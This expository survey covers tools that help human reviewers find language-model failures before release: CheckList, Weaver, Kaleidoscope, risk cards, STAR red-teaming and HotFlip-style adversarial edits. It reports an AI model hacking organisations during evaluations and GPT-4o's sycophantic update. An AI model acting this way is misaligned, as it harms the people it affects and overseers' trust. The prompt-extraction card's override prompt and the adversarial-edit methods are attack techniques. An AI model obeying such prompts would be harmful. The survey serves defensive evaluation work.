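# Tools that help human reviewers judge where a language model will fail before it is released

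## What reviewers judge before release, and why accuracy on a test set is not enough

In a pre-release review of a language model, people examine what the model does with chosen inputs and judge where it is likely to fail once others use it. A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text. Some language models only sort text into fixed categories, such as complaint or not a complaint. Others write free text in reply to a question, and recent ones also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps, which can include running code or operating other software. The *target model* is the model being considered for release. A *reviewer* is anyone who examines its behaviour before release, whether a developer, a domain expert or a paid annotator.

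A reviewer can read only a small fraction of what users will type, so the quality of a review depends heavily on which inputs the reviewer sees. In an *assisted review*, a tool chooses, generates, orders or annotates those inputs, and the reviewer still judges each one. Most controlled studies of such tools date from 2020 to 2023, and developers have since replaced the models studied.

### Who reviews, and what they decide

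Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, described review at three levels. A development team can test its own system, a compliance team or internal auditor can test it for the company, and an independent regulator can test it for a whole industry. They wanted people other than engineers to take part. Linguists know how people vary their spelling or mix languages, domain experts know the quirks of a task, such as that a system grading essays should not score them by length, and advocates for the people the system will affect can press for the tests that matter to them. Tan and colleagues conceded that not every system will have all of these reviewers.

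A large developer uses more kinds of checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed each ChatGPT update before release, as of May 2025. It ran automated tests on stored datasets, had internal experts spend significant time interacting with the model, checked it for dangerous behaviour, and then tried it on a small number of users. For its most capable models, it also used red teams, testers inside and outside the company who tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

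Reviewers' judgments help the developer decide whether to release the model, fix it and test again, restrict it to certain users or uses, or hold it back. Some schemes tie the reviewer's verdict directly to this decision. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked the people testing a model to grade each fault from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that the model might not be fit for production and 5 that no model with such a fault should be in production. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary framework tied to the EU's AI Act, providers go ahead with development, market release or use only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise reduce the risk until it is (Future of Life Institute, *Code of Practice Explorer*).

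Developers took the harsher options in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at both companies doubted their unreleased models could be released safely. A few days later, at the end of the month, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. One approach under consideration is to restrict the unreleased models to enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Holding a model back does not remove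 the risk, because the company's own staff continue to test and use it.

Companies sometimes release a model despite reviewers' concerns. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, although some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Within days it was clear that the model flattered people and fed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI rolled the update back. The company later said that launching had been the wrong call, and promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when the metrics look good. The case gives only limited support for human review, because the testers worried mostly about tone and style, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the account is OpenAI's own, written with hindsight.

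### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Before a reviewer sees a model, its developers have usually measured its *held-out accuracy*. They set aside some of their examples, train the model on the rest, and then calculate the share of the set-aside examples it gets right. This measure is easy to compute and lets developers compare one version of a model with the next. Ribeiro and colleagues called it a useful indicator, though they argued against relying on it alone. It becomes a problem when people treat it as the only test they need, which Tan and colleagues still found common in 2021.

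The set-aside examples come from the same source as the training examples, so they share its biases. If a company collected its messages through a web form, neither set contains the short, misspelt messages that customers send from a phone, and nobody has measured how the model handles them. Collecting more data from the same source does not fix this. Verma (2026) states in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* that the error rate on a benchmark matches the error rate in deployment only if the two sets of data follow roughly the same distribution.

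Biased data also lets models score well by using shortcuts, which are rules that give the right answer in the dataset for reasons that have little to do with the task. Verma's example is a widely used collection of real and fake news on which classifiers routinely score above 98%. The real articles all came from a single newswire, whose name appears in 99% of them and in almost none of the fake ones. A model can therefore sort the articles by publisher without assessing whether they are true. Deleting the agency's name hardly lowered the scores, because models could still use its house style. Verma's own classifiers (simple linear models and DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019) did little better than chance when ranking claims from an independent collection.

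Accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show where the errors fall. Errors concentrated in one kind of input can matter far more in use than they did in the test. Suppose a company trains a classifier to pick out complaints among its customers' messages, and the classifier gets 950 of 1,000 held-out messages right, or 95%. Only 20 of the 1,000 contain a negation, as in "I am not happy with the repair", and the classifier fails on 10 of those 20.

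| Held-out messages | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Without a negation | 980 | 940 | 95.9% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Now suppose that negations make up 20% of the messages in live traffic, where they made up 2% of the test set. Overall accuracy is the accuracy on each group multiplied by that group's share of the traffic, added up over the groups:

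- test set: 0.02 × 0.500 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 0.010 + 0.940 = 0.950
- live traffic: 0.20 × 0.500 + 0.80 × 0.959 = 0.100 + 0.767 = 0.867

Accuracy falls to about 87%. Out of every 1,000 live messages, the classifier now gets about 133 wrong instead of 50, and 100 of those 133 contain a negation. The model is the same in both lines, so the drop comes entirely from the change in the mix of messages.

The calculation assumes that the classifier does as well on each group in live use as it did in the test, but the test included only 20 messages with negations. The classifier failed on ten of them, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 27% to 73%, and so with live accuracy of about 82% to 91%. Breaking the test set down into groups is therefore only a partial remedy, because the groups that cause the most worry often have the fewest examples. *Reproducibility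 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the same problem with image classifiers. Its validation data held so few examples from minority groups that validation scores considerably overstated how well the corrected models performed on the test data.

### Test cases and failures

A reviewer who suspects that a model has trouble with negation can write more messages that contain it, or have a tool do so, instead of waiting for them to turn up in the data.

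A *test case* is an input together with a statement of what the model should or should not do with it. For example, the input might be "I am not happy with the repair", with the expectation that the model will label it a complaint. A *failure* is a valid test case on which the target model does not behave as it should. An *invalid test* has an implausible input or a wrong expectation, so failing it shows nothing about the model. Software that edits text can easily produce invalid tests. If a tool changes "The parcel never arrived" to "The parcel arrived" but keeps "complaint" as the expected label, a model that correctly gives a different label will be counted as failing. Tan and colleagues note that the edits in early work on automatic attacks against language systems often changed the meaning of the input, and therefore the right answer, so researchers overestimated how well their attacks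 worked.

A *counterfactual* is a real input in which a person or program has changed a few words to check whether the model's prediction changes when, and only when, it should. Replacing "Leeds" with "York" in a message about a broken kettle should leave the label unchanged, while inserting "not" before "happy" should usually flip it. Some tools are built almost entirely on counterfactuals. In *SparCAssist* (Zhang, Setty and Anand, 2022), annotators judge them to assess the risk of deploying a model.

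The *failure rate* is the share of test cases in a stated set on which the model fails. It does not measure how often the model fails in live use, since reviewers tend to pick cases where they expect trouble. A low rate needs as much care as a high one, because the tests may be easy. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial sentiment classifiers of 2019 passed some simple fairness tests, and concluded only that the classifiers were not unfair enough to fail such easy tests.

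### The steps of an assisted review

An assisted review has five steps: choosing what to test, generating cases, showing them to reviewers, collecting verdicts, and combining the verdicts into an estimate.

Reviewers first choose what to test, because every later step depends on that choice. For the hypothetical complaint classifier, the list might include negation, misspelling, sarcasm and messages that mix praise with blame. Tan and colleagues recommend that reviewers also decide what counts as a pass before anyone builds a test.

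The tool then generates cases by filling in templates, editing real messages, or using a *suggesting model*, a second language model inside the tool that writes test cases. It might produce 200 messages with negations, run the target model on them, and show the reviewer each input beside the model's output, perhaps with the most likely failures first. This order saves time, but a reviewer who stops after the first 50 cases will see a much higher failure rate than in the full 200.

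For each case, the reviewer has to decide whether the test is valid and, if so, whether the model failed and how seriously. Suppose the reviewer rejects 20 of the 200 messages as invalid and finds 90 failures among the remaining 180, a failure rate of 50%. If the tool had counted the 20 invalid tests as failures, the rate would have been 110 out of 200, or 55%, and the developers would have looked for faults that do not exist.

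The developer ultimately wants an estimate of *deployment risk*, which is how often and how badly the model is likely to fail in its intended use. Besides the failure rate on a given kind of input, this estimate needs the share of live inputs that are of that kind (the 20% in the example) and some view of how much harm a failure would do. Missing a complaint about a heater that smokes could lead to a fire, which is far worse than the nuisance of missing one about a late parcel.

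Averages can mislead at this stage too, because a system can pass a threshold on its average score while failing on one dimension of quality. *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) therefore sets a minimum standard for each dimension in its scheme for evaluating language models in high-stakes fields such as criminal justice. A system that falls short on any dimension goes back for revision. The team may also give up without releasing anything, which Komarla and Szymanski count as a legitimate outcome. If the system is released, Tan and colleagues propose monitoring it in use and revising the tests accordingly.

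### From labels to long answers and agents

The early tools mostly served classifiers, where the reviewer only had to decide whether a label was right. Free text rarely has a single right answer to compare with. In 2021 Tan and colleagues left raw language models out of their framework because it was unclear to them how to evaluate such a model's performance. A test case for free text still pairs an input with an expectation, but the expectation is now something like "should not invent a court ruling", and reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether an answer meets it. In Komarla and Szymanski's scheme, domain experts write a rubric and reviewers score each output on every dimension of it. Low agreement between the reviewers may mean that the rubric is ambiguous or that experts really do differ. With agents, the reviewer has to judge a record of many actions, and the last line of that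 record is a poor guide to the rest because an agent can complete its task by taking a step that nobody authorised. Reviewers also have more material to get through. According to KTVU, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its model Claude had hacked three organisations, which its staff found after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

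## Guiding reviewers on what to test

Most early testing tools helped reviewers write test cases but left them to decide what to test. Without guidance, they usually test a narrow set of behaviours. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) compares the usual practice to hill-climbing. A reviewer finds one fault, looks for similar ones, and ends up learning a lot about a small part of the model's behaviour. For example, reviewers of a model that detects toxic comments may think to test racist remarks and paraphrased insults, but someone who has never dealt with misinformation is unlikely to check whether the model detects misinformation used to spread hostility.

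Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, described the same habit among red teamers, who tend to target weaknesses they already know or can easily exploit. Paying people to find harms that are easy to recognise makes this worse. Attacks also often reflect the attackers' own lives, and in earlier studies most red teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities. Adding more people is expensive and may not help, because many of them can target the same weakness.

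### A fixed list of capabilities

The simplest remedy is to give reviewers a list. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method and accompanying software for testing language models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a tweet. The reviewer fills in a matrix. Its rows are capabilities, meaning things a model must be able to do with language, and its columns are types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested ten rows to start with:

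- vocabulary and parts of speech
- taxonomy, such as synonyms and antonyms
- robustness to typing errors and irrelevant changes
- names of people and places
- fairness
- the order of events in time
- negation
- coreference, or working out whom "he" or "she" refers to
- semantic roles, or who did what to whom
- logic, such as giving consistent answers

CheckList has three types of test. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple inputs with known answers that all test one behaviour. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "I didn't love the food" as negative. An *invariance test* changes the input in a way that should not affect the prediction. If a customer asks an airline to fly to Cuba, replacing Cuba with Canada should not change the predicted sentiment. A *directional expectation test* changes the input in a way that should move the prediction in a known direction, or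 at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive, and CheckList counts a failure if the score becomes more positive by over 0.1.

Invariance and directional tests compare two predictions, so reviewers can run them on unlabelled messages, which saves a lot of work. But a model that gives both versions of the Cuba tweet the same wrong label still passes the invariance test. A minimum functionality test would catch the error, though someone has to supply the right answer.

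Writing cases by hand is slow, so CheckList lets the reviewer write a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each slot. The software then produces every combination, so five negations, six verbs and twenty nouns give 600 sentences. The language model RoBERTa (2019) helps to fill the lists by suggesting words such as "enjoyed", "liked" and "regret" for the blank in "I really ___ the flight". The reviewer then sorts them into positive, negative and neutral.

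Ribeiro and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the effect of the list of capabilities from that of the templates. They recruited 18 people, 8 from industry and 10 from universities, who had all taken a graduate course in language processing or had equivalent experience. Each had two hours, including time for instructions, to test a version of BERT (a 2018 language model) that classified pairs of questions from the website Quora as duplicates or not. Six received no further guidance, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received the descriptions together with the templates and word suggestions. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests.

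| Average per person | No guidance | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Test cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug in this table is a test whose failures the participant considered at least worth investigating and fixing, however many of its cases failed. The list alone raised the average from 2.2 bugs to 5.5. Templates and word suggestions added another 0.7. The list therefore accounts for a little over 80% of the gain, although it was only a page of reminders and the templates were more elaborate software. Participants with templates had about forty times as many cases in each test, but this made little difference to how many bugs they found.

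With only six people in each group, the extra 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Ribeiro and colleagues reported a spread of ±1.7 around the average for the list alone and ±0.9 for the list with templates. They did not test a group with templates but no list, which would have shown what templates do by themselves. They still saw a use for the templates, because people without them sometimes tested the right thing, such as negation, with cases too similar to expose the fault.

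The list seems to have worked by reminding people of what they already knew. Anyone who has taken a graduate course in language processing has heard of negation and coreference, yet the unguided participants tested neither. They mostly tested typing errors, vocabulary and synonyms, with a few tests of semantic roles, while the participants with the list collectively covered every capability on it. Those participants also wrote more tests, and a larger share of their tests found serious bugs. Dividing the averages in the table shows that about 38% of the unguided participants' tests found a bug of severity 3 or more, compared with 54% of the tests by people who had only the list.

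It is less clear how far this result applies to other models. The BERT model had serious faults in almost every category, so a reviewer who moved to a new category was likely to find one. On a model with few faults, a broad list might lead reviewers to test many categories where nothing is wrong. The participants also graded their own bugs, although a new person who regraded them reached nearly the same totals.

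### A map of concepts for a new subject

CheckList's rows concern language in general, so they would remind someone reviewing the complaint classifier to try negation, but not messages about heaters that smoke. Ribeiro and colleagues told users to add capabilities for their own field, but reviewers must again rely on memory to think of them.

Weaver, a tool built by Yang and colleagues, uses a language model to generate suggestions for any subject. The reviewer types in a seed term, such as "online toxicity", and the tool sends the model a fixed series of requests, for example for types of online toxicity, its motives, and the means by which people spread it. These requests are based on 25 relations in ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. Each answer becomes a concept attached to the seed, so "spreading misinformation" appears as a means of spreading online toxicity. The tool repeats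 the requests for the new concepts to build a second layer, and goes deeper wherever the reviewer chooses. Yang and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model since superseded.

A map built in this way is too big to read through, so Weaver begins by showing ten concepts. The ten most relevant concepts might be near-synonyms, while the ten most varied might have little to do with the subject. Yang and colleagues therefore look for the selection that does best on both counts together:

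maximise w_E(G′) + α · w_V(G′), over all G′ ⊂ G with |G′| = k

G is the network of all candidate concepts, with a link between every pair. G′ is a selection of k concepts from that network, where k is initially ten. w_E(G′) is the sum of the distances between all pairs of selected concepts, so it is large when the concepts differ from one another. w_V(G′) is the sum of each selected concept's relevance to the term the reviewer is exploring. The positive number α sets how much relevance counts compared with variety.

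The tool measures distance with SentenceBERT, a model that turns phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrases have similar meanings. It measures relevance by how well GPT-2, an older language model, predicts a sentence stating that the concept often occurs in the context of the reviewer's term.

Suppose that a reviewer of the complaint classifier wants two concepts out of three. "Late delivery" has a relevance of 0.9, "delayed parcel" 0.8 and "sarcasm" 0.6. The distance between "late delivery" and "delayed parcel" is 0.1, and each of them is 0.8 from "sarcasm". With α = 1, the possible selections score as follows:

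- late delivery and delayed parcel: 0.1 + (0.9 + 0.8) = 1.8
- late delivery and sarcasm: 0.8 + (0.9 + 0.6) = 2.3
- delayed parcel and sarcasm: 0.8 + (0.8 + 0.6) = 2.2

The tool would show "late delivery" and "sarcasm". With α = 5, the first selection would score 8.6 and the second 8.3, so the reviewer would instead see two ways of saying that a parcel was late. A real map has far too many selections to compare, so Weaver uses an approximation. It starts with all the concepts and repeatedly drops the one with the lowest total of relevance and distances to the others, until ten remain.

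Yang and colleagues checked the maps against lists of concepts that people had drawn up for four tasks, such as detecting hateful memes. The maps contained about 91% of the listed concepts, and about 81% of the links they sampled from the maps were valid. The missing concepts were either very specific, such as old photographs in memes, or combined two ideas that the map contained only separately, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries.

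Yang and colleagues then tried Weaver with 20 graduate students. Each student tested how well ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) judged people's stance on feminism and on climate change, using Weaver for only one of the two tasks. The researchers varied which task came first and which one came with Weaver, so that neither practice nor the choice of task would favour one condition. On each task, the students tested the model for 25 minutes and then spent 5 minutes picking concepts that deserved further testing. With or without Weaver, they also had an earlier tool called AdaTest, which used a language model to suggest test cases.

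Participants identified 57.6% more concepts with Weaver than without it. The concepts were also more varied, covering 47.7% more groups when Yang and colleagues grouped similar ones. Both differences were statistically significant. But participants found about 11 failing test cases each, or 0.44 a minute, with or without the tool.

That null result is disappointing for a tool meant to improve testing, but it partly reflects how failures were counted. The CheckList experiment counted ten failing sentences about negation as one bug, while the Weaver experiment counted them as ten failures, so a participant who found ten versions of the same mistake scored as well as one who found ten different mistakes. A tool that leads people away from their first discovery is unlikely to raise that count. The number of separate areas in which each participant found a failure would have been a fairer measure.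 In a survey, 76% of participants agreed that Weaver helped them find more diverse bugs, but this reflects their impressions rather than a count of the bugs they found.

The gain in concepts may also be smaller than it looks, because participants with Weaver could select suggestions on the screen, whereas the others had to think of each concept and type it in. Extra concepts may have been of limited use in 25 minutes, since Yang and colleagues had noticed in a pilot that writing test cases for a concept took longer than finding the concept.

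Yang and colleagues reply that longer sessions would show a gain, because people without Weaver would run out of ideas while those with it kept going. Their data give this some support. As the session went on, participants without Weaver increasingly returned to groups of concepts they had already covered, and the gap between the conditions widened. But they did not test longer sessions. Their argument also assumes that the unexplored areas contain about as many failures as the obvious ones. If a model fails mostly in the obvious areas, a reviewer using Weaver will confirm that the rest is fine, which is worth knowing before a release but would not increase the number of failures found.

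The tool also introduced a bias. In the feminism task, participants who used it explored violence much more often than those who didn't, and they rarely explored science and engineering, which participants without it did consider. Yang and colleagues suspect that the suggestions anchored them. A team could reduce this effect by having reviewers write down their own ideas before opening the map, although the experiment did not test that order.

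Two practitioners also tried Weaver on products they were building, in sessions of about three hours with the researchers available to help. One was using a language model to turn transcripts into instructions, and discovered that the model always kept the steps in the order the speaker mentioned them, even when a different order would have been better. The other was building a tool that explains unfamiliar code to programmers. Weaver gave only generic suggestions until the seed term named beginners and the kind of code they struggle with. Finding that seed made the practitioner state the product's purpose explicitly for the first time. These anecdotes are encouraging, but neither practitioner had a comparison session without the tool.

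### Test sets grown from real messages

A reviewer may know which behaviour matters and still have trouble turning it into test cases. The moderators of an online forum can recognise an unacceptable comment, but they might struggle to describe all such comments in advance. In *Kaleidoscope* (2023), Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues described a tool that lets users start from a few real examples. They tried it on models that flag comments for removal from Reddit, where each forum (called a subreddit) has its own rules. Each user worked with 15,000 comments from a forum they knew.

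To test how a model handles insults against moderators, for instance, a user searches the comments for "mods". The tool groups similar results, and the user picks the comments that fit. The tool then represents each chosen comment as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, averages the lists, and retrieves the comments closest to that average. The user adds the ones that belong and searches again. This brings in comments the first search missed, such as complaints about censorship that never mention moderators by name. After four or five rounds in the worked example, the new results had become repetitive. The set then contained 187 comments, of which the model under test flagged only 34.2%.

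The user still decides what belongs in the set, and often gets a clearer idea of this while building it. In a study with 10 Reddit users and 3 moderators, one participant set out to collect racist comments and ended up with two sets, one of openly offensive remarks and one of racist views expressed in long arguments. Others came across slang and deliberate misspellings, such as "p1rate bay", and used them as new search terms. Participants took 3 to 12 minutes to build a set, and the sets contained 122 comments on average.

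Several participants used the results to decide whether a model would suit their forum. One found that the model caught 98% of personal attacks but only 8% of comments about piracy. He doubted it would suit a forum about films, where piracy was a common problem, but thought it might help in another forum he moderated, where most removals were for insults. Another participant was pleased that the model caught roughly two-thirds of comments accusing other users of making up their stories, because the human moderators caught fewer.

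Kaleidoscope can also compare how a model treats two sets of comments. One participant found that the model was 25.3% less likely to flag transphobic attacks than homophobic ones, but replacing "gay" with "trans" in the homophobic attacks made no significant difference. The two kinds of attack differ in more than the name of the target, which is all a word swap changes. Comparing real comments includes the other differences but cannot show which of them caused the gap. The cause may simply be that one set contains longer comments.

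Suresh and colleagues also showed how much a failure rate depends on how the test set was built. They tested whether a model would flag political comments, which the forum r/funny does not allow. They used CheckList's templates to generate two sets, of 30,600 and 8,800 sentences, and the model failed on 99% of one and 86% of the other. They then used a tool called Errudite to find 124 real comments that mentioned politicians, not all of them political, and the model failed on 80%. On 272 comments collected with Kaleidoscope, it failed on 66%. They suggest that this last rate is lower because political comments in that forum are often insulting, and the model does flag insults.

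These figures don't measure the model's failure rate on all political comments in r/funny. The template sentences follow a few patterns the researchers made up, and the Kaleidoscope set contains only comments that they recognised as political and that resembled those already chosen. The real comments are probably a better guide to what the model would receive in use. However, participants in the user study often added whole clusters after skimming them, so their sets may include comments that didn't belong, and any "failure" on those comments would be invalid.

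The method also depends on having enough real examples. A participant who wanted positive discussions of gay and transgender people from r/funny kept getting hostile comments because the data contained so few positive ones. Reviewers of a new product may have no messages from its users. The user study had no control group, so it shows that people can use the tool and learn from it, but not that they find more failures with it than without it.

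### Guidance by kind of harm

Reviewers of models that write free text often start from the harm an answer could do. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposed a short document for each risk, which people can share and reuse across models. A card names and describes the risk, places it in existing classifications of harm, and gives evidence that the harm is real. It also lists who could be harmed and how, what else must happen for the harm to occur, and an example prompt with a harmful answer.

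Their card on *prompt extraction*, for instance, covers cases where a model reveals confidential instructions from its developer. The developer could lose money or reputation, and the company providing the model could face legal action. These harms require an outsider to obtain the real instructions, recognise them as genuine and use them. The card's example is a prompt that tells the model to ignore its previous directions and repeat the start of its instructions. A reviewer who reads the card knows what to try and what to check before calling the result harmful.

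An assessment begins with a description of the product and its users, because the same behaviour can be dangerous in one product and harmless in another. False statements matter much more when people ask the model about politics than when they use it to write fiction. The team then selects the relevant cards and decides who is qualified to judge each one. Reviewers start with the prompts on the cards, then rephrase them, run them several times, and put them in other settings such as a poem. They record how many prompts they tried, and which ones did and did not produce harm.

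Derczynski and colleagues wanted people to probe models by hand. Automatic detectors of harmful text make mistakes, work best in widely spoken languages and go out of date, and a team that only sees their scores learns little about how the model behaves. With manual probing, however, two teams can use the same card but probe to very different depths, which makes their results hard to compare.

Weidinger and colleagues gave reviewers much tighter instructions. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. For each conversation, they followed instructions built from up to five randomly chosen parts. The instructions named the safety rule to break, how hard to push, and the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. Red teamers were also told to choose a topic before starting. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions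 also named a demographic group to target.

Random assignment spread the attacks fairly evenly over the chosen demographic groups, except those for which Weidinger and colleagues could not recruit enough people, such as Hispanic men. Random assignment also let them look for patterns afterwards without collecting more data. The model was no more likely to produce stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another, but it produced more stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A reviewer working through separate lists of races and genders could have missed this. Weaver's maps also tended to leave out such combinations.

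Testing combinations takes many conversations because the options multiply. A team that wants 50 conversations for every combination of four ethnic groups and three genders needs 600 (4 × 3 × 50). Instructions with more parts are also harder to follow. Weidinger and colleagues used at most five parts, and suggested that specialists might do better using the instructions as inspiration.

STAR has weaker evidence than its summary suggests for the claim that its instructions improved coverage of the risks. The paper compares its conversations with two older collections, one from the AI company Anthropic and one from the hacker conference DEF CON, after sorting the conversations into twenty themes by similarity. The caption of the resulting map describes the coverage of the three collections as similar, and the counts support this. The three most common themes made up 56% of the STAR conversations,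 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The instructions did clearly determine where the attacks went, since the most common STAR themes were bias over gender and race, racism, and medical questions, all of which the instructions had asked for.

The comparison also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model had behaved badly. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 30% of these, but only 1.3% of the STAR conversations and even less of the other two collections. Some of that gap is deliberate, since STAR targeted social harms rather than everyday mistakes. Still, reviewers can follow their instructions perfectly and rarely test what users complain about most.

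Weidinger and colleagues did not have a comparison group attack the same model without the detailed instructions, so we can't tell from their study whether the instructions helped red teamers find more failures. They did find that members of the targeted group, who carried out half of the attacks on it, were no more successful than outsiders. Membership mattered more in judging the results. Members of the targeted group saw a violation in 50% of the hate-speech conversations they rated, compared with 41% for outsiders. When two raters disagreed strongly, a third read their reasons and gave another verdict.

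Choosing and filling in risk cards for a new product takes time. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates part of this work. The program takes a description of a use, such as voice commands in a car, and a risk from a standard list of 24, such as unfair discrimination. It combines them into a claim, "unfair discrimination is a risk in voice commands for cars", and splits the claim into smaller ones about parts of the system. It searches the web, including scientific papers and policy documents, for evidence on each smaller claim, and a language model labels the passages as supporting or contradicting it. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, the program treats the risk as relevant. The finished card shows the evidence with its sources.

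Tirupathi and colleagues tried this on 200 real incidents, rewritten as descriptions of a planned system, and on 120 invented pairs, each combining a use with a risk that did not apply to it. LITMUS recognised the risk in 196 of the incidents but also reported one in 33 of the invented pairs. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that answered without searching, did about as well, with 199 and 32. When the researchers reworded the claim to state that the risk did not apply, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly reported a risk in 55 of the invented pairs and LITMUS in 11. However, LITMUS then missed the risk in 23 of the real incidents, while GPT-OSS-120B missed none. Only a third of 75 references given by GPT-OSS-120B matched the title of a real paper. A reviewer can trace the evidence on a LITMUS card to its source, although LITMUS does not check the quality of that source.

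Published evidence can also give false reassurance. In one of the incidents, the property company Zillow closed its house-buying division after its price predictions proved inaccurate. LITMUS found papers describing accurate price models and ruled out poor performance as a risk. The program also treats a lack of evidence as evidence against a risk. This is a serious drawback for new kinds of system. Tirupathi and colleagues found, for example, much less literature on the risks of several AI agents working together than on discrimination. They recommend using the cards alongside experts who can anticipate harms that nobody has documented yet.

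For the human check, three experts looked at 50 of the program's records. They judged whether the risk made sense for the use described, whether the retrieved passage was relevant to it, and whether the program had correctly labelled the passage as supporting or contradicting the claim. The program's answers matched the majority view of the experts 98% of the time on the first question, 81% on the second and 86% on the third. The experts themselves often disagreed, and any two of them gave the same answer on the labels only 62% of the time. These checks measured the quality of the cards, and the experts did not use the cards to test a model.

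Neither Derczynski and colleagues nor Tirupathi and colleagues report an experiment comparing how many failures reviewers found with and without risk cards. The closest evidence that Tirupathi and colleagues cite comes from user studies of a different document, the Impact Assessment Card, which presents an AI system's risks and benefits visually. People completed tasks more successfully and produced better work with it than with conventional impact reports. Those studies compared ways of communicating known risks and did not test whether reviewers found new failures in a model.

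## Showing reviewers small edits that change a prediction

Lists of capabilities and maps of concepts help reviewers choose a subject to test. Other tools automatically search for the wording on which a model fails. They change as few words of a real input as possible until the model's prediction flips, and a person then judges whether the prediction should have changed. In CheckList's invariance tests, by contrast, the reviewer decides in advance what to change.

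Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Suppose a program changes "I love this movie" to "I hate this movie" and the label turns negative. The classifier is right, because the review now means the opposite. If the program changes "I like this movie" to "I like this film" and the label turns negative, the classifier has failed, because the meaning is the same. The program might also produce "I seventh this movie", which is an invalid test because no label is correct for it. A reviewer has to tell these cases apart, because the program detects only that the prediction changed.

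Small edits also make a failure easier to trace. When two sentences differ by one word and get different labels, the developer knows which word to investigate. If the whole sentence was rewritten, any of the changes could be responsible.

### How SparCAssist finds an edit

Zhang and colleagues' tool, SparCAssist, relies on the target model's *loss* for a label, a number that rises as the model considers that label less probable. To turn a positive prediction negative, the tool therefore looks for edits that lower the loss for "negative". It follows these steps:

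1. It picks a review at random from a dataset. The review needs no label, because the tool compares the model's predictions with one another.
2. A separate model called ExPred marks the *rationale*, the words it treats as the basis of the prediction.
3. The tool scores the words in the rationale and chooses one or more positions to edit.
4. At each position, it looks for the replacement that should lower the loss for the opposite label the most.
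5. It runs the target model on the resulting candidates, each with one new word, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the prediction flips or it has replaced five words.

The limit of five comes from Zhang and colleagues' experience with the tool, for which they give no figures.

ExPred does more than highlight words. Zhang, Rudra and Anand (2021), in *Explain and Predict, and then Predict Again*, define a rationale as a part of the input short enough to show what matters and sufficient for a correct prediction on its own. ExPred works in two stages, both of which use BERT. The first stage learns to predict the label and mark the rationale together, from texts in which people have marked the words that justify the label. Training minimises

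L = L_task + λ · L_exp

where L_task is the penalty for wrong labels, L_exp is the penalty for marking the wrong words, and λ sets how much the marking counts. Most words in a review do not belong to the rationale, so a model could keep L_exp low by marking almost nothing. To prevent this, training gives extra weight to whichever kind of word is rarer in the text. The second stage replaces every unmarked word with a full stop and predicts the label from what is left.

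Since ExPred's second stage reads only the rationale, its predictions cannot depend on any other word. But SparCAssist lets reviewers upload the model they want to assess, which may rely on words that ExPred does not mark. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, the uploaded model also receives the input with everything outside the rationale masked. A model that will read whole reviews after release may react differently to the same edit when the rest of the text is present, so it would be sensible to rerun each flip on the full review.

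### Two ways to choose the new word

SparCAssist can use HotFlip to choose replacements. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed this method to fool classifiers by changing single letters. In one of their examples, a classifier labeled an article about Soweto as world news with 57% confidence. After they changed "mood" to "mooP", it classified the article as science and technology with 95% confidence.

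To find the most damaging change by brute force, a program would have to run the model once for every possible change. With ten positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, that means about 300,000 runs. HotFlip instead estimates the effect of every replacement from one run of the model and one calculation of the *gradient*, which measures how the loss responds to tiny changes in the input. If a program replaces symbol a with symbol b at some position, the estimated change in loss is

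ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

J is the loss for the correct label. The input has one entry for each possible symbol at the position, set to 1 for the symbol present and 0 for the others. The entries for a and b are x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾. HotFlip picks the replacement with the largest ΔJ because a higher loss for the correct label makes a mistake more likely. *White-to-Black* (2019) and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) also describe HotFlip as maximising this loss.

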